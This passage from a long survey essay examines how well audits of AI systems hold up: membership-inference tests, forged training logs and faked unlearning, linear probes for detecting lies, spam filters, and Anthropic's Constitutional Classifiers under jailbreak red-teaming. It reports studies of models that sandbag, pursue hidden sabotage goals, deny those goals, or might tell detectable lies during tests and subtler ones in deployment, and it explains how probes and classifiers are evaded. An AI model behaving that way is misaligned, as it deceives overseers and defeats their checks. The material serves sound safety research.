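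Meeus and colleagues trained a similar word-counting classifier on six datasets, some of them built by researchers from the same group. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to above 0.99. For the Gutenberg books, the group had originally matched members and non-members by year of first publication, but the classifier still separated them almost perfectly because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book reduced the AUROC only to 0.89. On random splits of the Pile, where members and non-members should not differ systematically, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55.

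It did reach 0.68 on the code in a filtered split that Duan and colleagues released. Their membership tests had scored about the same on code. This was their one apparent success, and it may have come from the filtering, which removed held-back code that resembled the training data.

When a blind test does well, an attack's score is no evidence that the attack detected membership, though it may have. Meeus and colleagues therefore also ran the attacks on the random split, leaving out the code. Neither the older methods nor five newer ones that had supposedly beaten them did significantly better than guessing.

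Researchers have kept building datasets with this flaw. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, December 2025) reported a blind AUROC of 0.99 on an image set where the best published attack scored 0.94.

### LiRA at scale

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether stronger attacks would work where tests that used little compute had failed. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the audited model was trained for one pass on the amount of data usually recommended for its size, LiRA's AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699.

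That is better than guessing, but weak. In the worked example above, the two curves were two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If every document behaved alike, an AUROC of 0.7 would mean a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the test would catch only about 6% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate.

LiRA's most confident predictions were not reliable. Hayes and colleagues tested it on a pool of documents, half of which were in the model's training data. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not. Changing the order of the training data could also flip the prediction for a single document.

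Repetition makes membership easier to detect. On one model, AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. The tests do much better on fine-tuning, which often involves several passes over a small dataset. Emelyanov and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether a given example was in an image-and-text model's fine-tuning data. With random splits, its AUROC was at least 0.96 on the model it was built for, but fell as low as 0.66 on models from another family.

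The largest model that Hayes and colleagues tested is tiny by current standards. When they kept the dataset fixed, larger models were more vulnerable, so frontier models might reveal more about their training data than these results suggest. But to run LiRA on a frontier model, an auditor would have to train more than a hundred similar models.

### Why a better test would still not be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary documents could give a court convincing evidence, however good the test became. A judge would need to know its false-alarm rate, which for a document x is

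false-alarm rate = Pr[the test flags x in model f], with f trained on the developer's data without x

To measure this, the claimant would have to train many models the way the developer did, on the same data minus one document. The claimant knows neither the data nor the method, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

Claimants can measure how often the test flags other documents that are certainly not in the training data, but this rate can differ from the false-alarm rate for x. Suppose half of all models trained without x would happen to have a low loss on it, while every other unseen document always has a high loss. The measured false-alarm rate would be zero, but the true rate for x would be 50%. Documents that are certainly unseen are also usually newer, so the problem with dates applies here too.

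Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but not on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne", because the web contains reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web and training the model again.

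A low loss is almost worthless as evidence against a developer who denies using a document. Developers who test their own models don't have this problem, since they can hold back random documents and, for small models, retrain. A weak test may also still be useful for deciding which documents to examine more closely.

### Canaries and verbatim extraction

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence. One uses a canary, a random string that a publisher plants in its own text. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to every article, in a part of the page's code that readers don't see. If it later suspects a developer, it computes the model's loss on the real number and on others it might have drawn, and ranks them. If the developer never used the number, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. So if the publisher makes an accusation only when the real number is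 among the top k of N candidates,

false-alarm rate ≤ k / N

If the audit requires a place in the top 10 of 1,000, its false-alarm rate is at most 1%. This bound holds for any model, without the need to train another one, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw rather than from training.

The canary must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, and it must be in place before the developer collects the data, which rules out books already in circulation. The bound also covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss a model that was trained on the text. A model that sees a number once among trillions of words may retain no trace of it, and the developer's cleaning software may delete it. Publishers can instead watermark the text itself and test whether the model has learned the pattern. According to Zhang and colleagues, this works even when only 5% of the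 training text is watermarked, but few publishers supply close to 5% of a large model's data.

Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is an implausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible options at each token, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and a claimant who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so this is only a guide, but studies that required long, unpredictable passages have reported no false alarms. A match still doesn't show where the developer got the text, which could have come from a copy on another site.

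Failure to extract a document from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the documents that LiRA had rated most likely to be members. Among those that really were members, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Fabricating a claim and denying one

All of these problems arise when nobody is trying to cheat. In a lawsuit, both sides have a reason to.

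A claimant can choose what to submit. If a publisher runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 articles the developer never used, it gets about 100 false hits and can take only those to court. A dishonest claimant could also wait until the model is released, then pick a string it happens to rank first and call that the "random" canary. Publishing a hash of the canary and its alternatives in advance would prevent this, just as commitments stop a trainer from rewriting a log. With extraction, a claimant can put the passage in the prompt and ask the chatbot to repeat it. A long search for the right prompt can have the same effect and be harder to notice, so a court would need to know how many prompts the claimant tried.

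The developer can withhold the token probabilities that most tests need. It could also reword documents slightly before training. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training documents, the tests classified the altered versions as unseen, often more confidently than documents that really were unseen. The tests should fail in much the same way if a developer trains on altered versions and the claimant tests the originals.

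A developer can also attack the auditor's credibility. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. An accused company can demonstrate this to a judge, and the objection would be valid even if the company had used the data. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error, in which altered training examples passed as unseen. In both cases, the test can't reliably tell an exact training example from its near neighbours.

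### Data forging and claims of unlearning

A developer might instead answer an accusation with a training log that omits the document. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies this kind of defence, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* had already shown how to forge such a log. Unlike a thief who attacks proof-of-learning with only the final weights, the developer has the genuine log and needs to change only the steps that used the document.

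Data forging, as this is called, works because a training step averages the gradients of a whole batch. If the developer replaces one example x in a batch of b with another example x′, the weights after the step change by

(η / b) × (gradient on x − gradient on x′)

With 1,000 examples per batch and a learning rate η of 0.01, replacing one example changes the next checkpoint by a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the two examples' gradients. The attack in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* replaces the whole batch. It draws many random batches that leave out the unwanted example, computes the step for each, and logs the batch whose result is closest to the real next checkpoint. The forged log keeps the genuine checkpoints and falsifies only the record of the data. On a small network for handwritten digits, the error between the computed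 and real checkpoints was about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

A company could use the same forged log to fake unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and the surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain without it. The company could claim to have retrained but keep its old model. The paper concludes that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can show that a company removed the data, because training with and without the data can lead to the same weights. An auditor therefore has to check the procedure the company used to remove it.

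Later work found these forgeries less exact than they had seemed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated the training of four small models on the same and different hardware. The errors from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest repeats, so a verifier who based the tolerance on those differences would notice them. They also cited a proof by Baluta and colleagues that the existing methods can't produce an error of exactly zero, which means a tolerance of zero would rule them out. They considered zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, but Cankaya's emulator, which matched GPU results bit for bit during inference, has since weakened that objection.

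A better method might still produce an exact forgery. Suliman and colleagues showed that, for simple networks, finding one means solving a system of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but the forger needs one that is also a valid image, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The researchers conjecture that finding such an image may be computationally infeasible. Their conjecture resembles the hardness assumptions used in cryptography, but it lacks the decades of attempted attacks that support them.

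*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that usable substitutes are rare under certain conditions. The volume of the set of data points whose gradient lies within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance divides this bound by about 10¹⁵. A forger who picked examples at random would almost never find a substitute, but a forger can search for one instead. Dixit and colleagues argue that substitutes would look unnatural and that statistical tests could spot them, but a forger could also search for substitutes that pass those tests.

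Some substitutes look entirely natural because they are near copies of the deleted data. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses these and a gap in zero-knowledge proofs of training. A developer who chooses the batches can truthfully prove that it trained on a substitute batch, picked to have the same effect as the original. *zkUnlearner* closes this gap by having a verifiable random function choose the batches. Random choice doesn't help with near copies, which have almost the same effect in any batch. For those, the developer must also prove how closely each example's update resembles that of the deleted data, so that the auditor can flag close matches. Web text overlaps so much that an auditor of a language model would probably find many innocent matches, and deleting one copy of a text may change little while the others remain.

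## Deception probes

A deception probe uses a model's activations to infer whether the model is lying, whereas membership tests use its outputs to infer which documents its developer used. The output alone is often not enough to detect a lie, because whether "I don't know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model has the answer.

### Fitting a direction

Most deception probes are linear. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train one. Researchers take a list of simple facts and insert each as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, so the recorded text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true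 or false. The words are the same under both instructions, so the probe can only pick up differences that the instruction caused in the activations.

A logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two sets of activations. For an activation h,

probability of deception = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a simpler version in which w is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. To score a new reply, the researchers average the probe's output over its tokens. They usually set the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies in ordinary conversations score above it.

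Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. In training, honest replies average (0, 0) and deceptive ones (2, 2), so we can take w to be (1, 1). A reply whose three tokens have activations (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2) gets token scores of 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. If the threshold is 2.5, which 1% of ordinary replies exceed, the probe flags this reply.

Suppose the first number rises when the model states something it believes to be false, and the second rises when it plays a character unlike its usual self. The training lies raised both because the model was following an instruction to pretend. A lie in the model's own voice, at (2, 0), scores 2 and passes, while a harmless bedtime story, at (0, 3), scores 3 and triggers the alarm. The direction (1, 0) would have classified both correctly, but the training data gives no reason to choose it.

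### Insider trading and sandbagging

The best-known test of this recipe is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They tried the probe on scenarios where the model had a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip against company policy and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. In others, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) or plays a character with an incentive to lie. Natarajan and colleagues give the AUROCs as above 0.96 on datasets such as sandbagging and insider trading. The reported catch rate was at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, according to Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*

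When Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across the harmless conversations, but the probe classifies a reply by its average token score. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless replies, as intended, the catch rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the catch rate.

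The probe also sometimes flagged honest replies as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play, much like the bedtime story above.

### Lies the probes missed

Later in 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a much broader test. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four open-weight models under test (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, *The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). At the usual threshold, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

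Moustafa and colleagues ran several probes on four of these datasets with one of the models, Mistral Small. The table gives AUROCs for two of the probes. The first is a logistic probe trained on other data and read two thirds of the way through the network. The second was trained on half of the same dataset, and it also had the advantage of reading the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

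| Lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, on instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is further from chance than 0.84. The probe separated false denials of knowledge from honest answers fairly well, but it scored the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing its sign would fix that but ruin its results on the false claims in the first row, so someone who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't choose the sign.

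Al Zami and colleagues found a likely reason in the wording of the replies. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the last dataset include a denial of knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that checks for such a denial, without reading activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that reacts to the words of a denial can therefore score very high or very low, depending on whether its training data linked those words to lying or to honesty. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on this dataset at an early layer. A similar probe at the middle layer scored 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold.

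To remove the effect of wording, they compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Directions built from the activations of role-played liars scored at most 0.721. This is not evidence that they detect lying, because 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733. They then built another direction by making the model give the same denial after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer. That direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, just beat the random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, which had only 34 lies.

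Some models' activations therefore seem to carry information about whether a denial is true. This isn't certain, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the direction may partly reflect that difference. The signal is also too weak to rely on. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

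### What the probes learned instead

In the standard recipe, researchers write the model's reply, so the model never decides to lie. Such training data are called off-policy. Al Zami and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues (2026), who found that probes do worse when trained on text the model did not generate. This is plausible because reading someone else's lie may not put a model in the same state as composing one. But off-policy data can't fully explain why probes fail, since Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained almost entirely on off-policy text in *Telling FIBS* and got some of the best results so far.

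A better-supported explanation is that the probes track something that accompanied lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data in which the suspected substitute accompanies true answers instead of lies. In one test, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.17, so it mostly ranked the true answers as the lies. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4, and that one ranked answers backwards in other tests.

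von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The Goldowsky-Dill probe separated these characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction, it fell to 0.438. Much of the earlier score had presumably come from the difference between the instructions.

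Their own probe, trained partly on questions where the instruction demanded the wrong answer, scored 0.976 on the same-instruction test. It also scored perfectly on all three tests for substitutes, though they had designed its training data to pass those. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.171 on the same-instruction test, so there is probably at least one more substitute that nobody has identified.

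Models also represent different kinds of lie differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe also worked on the other kinds. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question because the user claims expertise and prefers a different one. The probes' AUROC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. They conclude that a model has some directions that mark truth in general and others that mark only one kind, and that a probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of both.

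Yoo and Skapars (2026) reached a similar view in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probe, trained on role-played deception in a small Llama model, had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most, the two lower scores rose by 0.22 and 0.23. The role-play data contained a direction that carried over to the other tests, but ordinary fitting didn't find it.

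However, they chose those directions using labelled lies from the test scenario. When a language model instead chose the directions that looked general, based on examples, the score on the harder insider-trading test improved to 0.881, but the sandbagging score improved only to 0.662.

Natarajan and colleagues found the same limit in a different way. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts. On one set of questions that pressured the model to contradict what it knew, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, and instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each of ten datasets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the best single choice for all ten raised it only to 0.721. They advise organisations to match their probes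 to the deception they fear most, which is sensible if an organisation knows what kind of deception to look for.

### Labelling a lie

All of these scores depend on someone having labelled the lies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a detector. Labelling a response as deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and neither is visible in the transcript.

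A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this kind of deception with that of animals, from the stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any plan, to the poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Safety researchers worry about the poker player's kind. A detector could work on one kind and fail on the other, so testing it on data that mix the two is a poor measure of how well it detects either.

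Role-play is harder to distinguish from deception. In a benchmark called MASK, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the President that all was well. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most of the models described most of the benchmark as implausible. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may say false things without trying to deceive anyone, as an actor does. The insider-trading scenario also gives the model a character to play, so the early successes may have come from detecting acted deception.

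A prompt can also change what the model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. After the first prompt, Gemini may sincerely believe its false claim to be Qwen.

Researchers disagree about which statements to label as lies, and no probe could satisfy both of the following schemes. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earth character's false answer as a lie because the ordinary assistant would contradict it. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, and a *true* statement counts as the lie because it defies the request.

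Some labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama answers in the *Liars' Bench* dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions. Its judgments conflicted with 34% of the answer keys behind the "lying" labels and 13% of those behind the "honest" ones. Mislabeling may partly explain why even the probe trained on that dataset reached only 0.82 in the table above.

Researchers can avoid judging a model's intentions by looking only for statements it believes to be false, but they still need to know its beliefs. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models that reason in writing before they answer, gave them hidden beliefs or goals, and kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed the belief. One model had learned that its user was a woman. When it translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée", but when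 asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but fell to 0.52 on these models. A newer probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning gave away, which gave it an unfair advantage. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires a way to detect the lie. The test data therefore leave out any lie that nobody can yet detect.

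The shortage of trustworthy labels also affects training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify models that were hiding their abilities. For much of the exercise, the team had no task on which it could be sure the models were trying their best. It later trained probes on transcripts from a weaker model instead, but the probes failed on at least one of the sandbagging models.

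### The case for probes

Despite all this, probes have advantages. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum per response, from activations the model has already produced. This takes so little compute that developers can run a probe on every response, and some already use probes in their misuse filters. A text monitor, usually a second language model that reads what the first one wrote, needs far more compute. It may also depend on the first model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

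The strongest evidence for probes comes from an October 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled a statement false mainly when it contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. Such a label can be checked against the transcript, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. They also replaced the linear probe with larger ones, including a small network that combines information from many layers and tokens.

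Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside their assigned one. In one of the two test environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than the main text monitor. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, and some of the most capable commercial models performed poorly as monitors after their providers blocked many of the requests.

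Probes also told false denials from true ones where no text monitor could. Two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. Of eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, five had probe AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

This may not have required a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe scored only 0.63 on the model trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model didn't believe it had the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but if any miss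 can be attributed to a wrong label, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the probe.

A probe and a text monitor use different evidence, so one can catch what the other misses. A text monitor can recognise a harmful action even when the model has said nothing false, and a probe may detect a lie that reads like an honest answer. Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among several. They consider it far out of reach to use a lie detector to establish with 95% confidence that a model lacks a particular hidden goal.

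### The inspected model as adversary

In the earlier cases, people forged the training logs and rewrote the essays. With a deception probe, the adversary may be the model whose activations the probe reads. The model can evade the probe without information about it or a plan to do so, because training sets the weights that produce the activations. Anything that changes a model's behaviour can therefore also change what the probe measures.

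Ordinary training can weaken deception probes even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. In the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on plain truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a more severe case, in which reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes left them with an average AUROC of 0.376 outside their training domain.

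That paper questions whether such probes measured truth at all. When a model follows an instruction to answer truthfully, the true answer is also the requested one, so a probe fitted to those replies could be tracking either. When the instruction is to lie, the two answers differ, and a probe that tracks the requested answer scores far below chance. A collapse in the score is therefore weak evidence that training has erased the model's representation of truth. Either way, an overseer relying on the probe misses the lies. More generally, optimisation can make such monitors stop firing while the deception continues.

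The same model can also pass or fail depending on the context in which an auditor questions it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its denials when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but 2% when it described a free user, for whom the model had learned to behave normally. The researchers suggest that in the free-user setting the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who asked as a free user would get a clean result, even though the probe works in the enterprise setting.

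Cooney and colleagues describe how a model that recognised a test could deliberately tell detectable lies while a lie detector was being evaluated and save subtler ones for deployment. They know of no direct study of this behaviour. They did not train any model to evade the detectors in their own experiments, and they call doing so an important next step.

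## Spam filters and misuse classifiers

Most of the detectors described so far did much worse once somebody tried to beat them. Spam filters are a partial counterexample, because email providers have kept these learned detectors running for decades even though spammers earn money by getting past them. Misuse classifiers, which stop people from using AI models to make weapons or break into computers, are newer and work similarly.

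### Spam as a game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. They studied naive Bayes, the standard filter of the time, which adds up evidence word by word:

score = log (P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + sum over words of log (P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in ordinary mail lower it. A spammer can therefore disguise a message by changing its words, but each change makes the message a little worse at selling. In the model, the spammer looks for the changes that bring the score under the threshold with the least loss of selling power, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the value of getting the message delivered.

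Suppose a spammer gains 20 units from a delivered message and loses 1 unit for each word added to disguise it, and each added word lowers the message's spam score by 0.5. A message that scores 6 above the filter's threshold needs 12 extra words, so it is worth disguising. A message that scores 15 above the threshold needs 30, so the spammer gives up on it.

The filter can anticipate this. For each message x′ that arrives, it computes

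P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message just under the threshold then looks more suspicious if several kinds of blocked spam would have ended up there.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and one designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The second filter missed 93 of the spam messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

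These results depend on the filter moving last. The spammer knows the ordinary filter perfectly but doesn't know that a new one has replaced it, which is the reverse of an adaptive attack. When both sides kept adapting, the word-adding game never settled. The filter began to treat words that spammers had overused as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam.

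In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could evade a filter without knowing how it works. The spammer sends test messages to his own account and sees which ones arrive. They proved that if the filter adds up word scores, the spammer can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many word changes as the smallest one that works. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of words, so it stays manageable even for a large vocabulary.

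Lowd and Meek then simulated the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the spammer tried. More than half of the disguises had a cost within 17% of the minimum. However, the filters did not change during the attack, and Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether what a spammer learns about a filter would stay useful if the provider retrained it often.

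### What keeps spam filters useful

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9%, about 14 million unwanted emails would still get through daily. That is roughly one for every 170 users, based on the 2.5 billion users given in Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* from December 2024. The true number may be higher, because Google can't count spam that neither its systems nor its users recognise.

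Each time users report a message as spam, they label one that the filter missed. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) described a new language model that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. Google can also retrain the filter on its own servers and apply the new version to all later mail, so a spammer's old disguise may stop working overnight.

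Some protection against spam comes from email authentication, which doesn't rely on a learned model. It lets the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names, often by using a digital signature. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe. The company stepped up its rejections of non-compliant mail in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

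Spammers can authenticate their mail too, so passing the check doesn't show that anybody wants the message. But authentication ties complaints to a domain. Once a domain has a bad reputation, rewording the message won't help, and the spammer has to set up another domain.

A missed spam message usually wastes only a few seconds of the recipient's time, although a successful phishing email can do far more harm. Losing a legitimate message is often worse than receiving spam, so Dalvi and colleagues penalised false alarms 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as misses. Providers can therefore choose a threshold that produces very few false alarms. In *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, Van Allen (2015) reported that Gmail put less than 0.05% of wanted mail in the spam folder.

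A filter that stops 99.9% of spam forces spammers to send about 1,000 messages for each one that arrives. Many spammers can't make money at that rate. A spam filter succeeds if it makes attacks more expensive and lets fewer through, even though it guarantees nothing about any particular message.

### Constitutional Classifiers

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an extra layer of defence at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and has a language model generate training examples of each. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another scores the answer after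 every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can extend the list and generate more examples.

They mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to almost every question in a domain. They argued that someone without expertise would need one to get through a long technical process. For example, if an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. This goal disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because a jailbreak that works on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The calculation also overstates the protection, because a real attacker could retry the failed steps or look for the missing answers elsewhere.

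In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. No single report answered all ten target questions, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got six fully detailed answers across their reports. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A second learned verifier, a language model, graded the answers, and the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in its grading.

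A later version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants in a public demo in February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people then got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

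Anthropic pointed out that real attackers would have a harder time than the demo's participants. Its grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a non-expert would otherwise struggle to judge. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, whereas in deployment the company could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. This objection is reasonable, but the demo didn't test how quickly Anthropic could find and fix a weakness.

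### The 2026 successor

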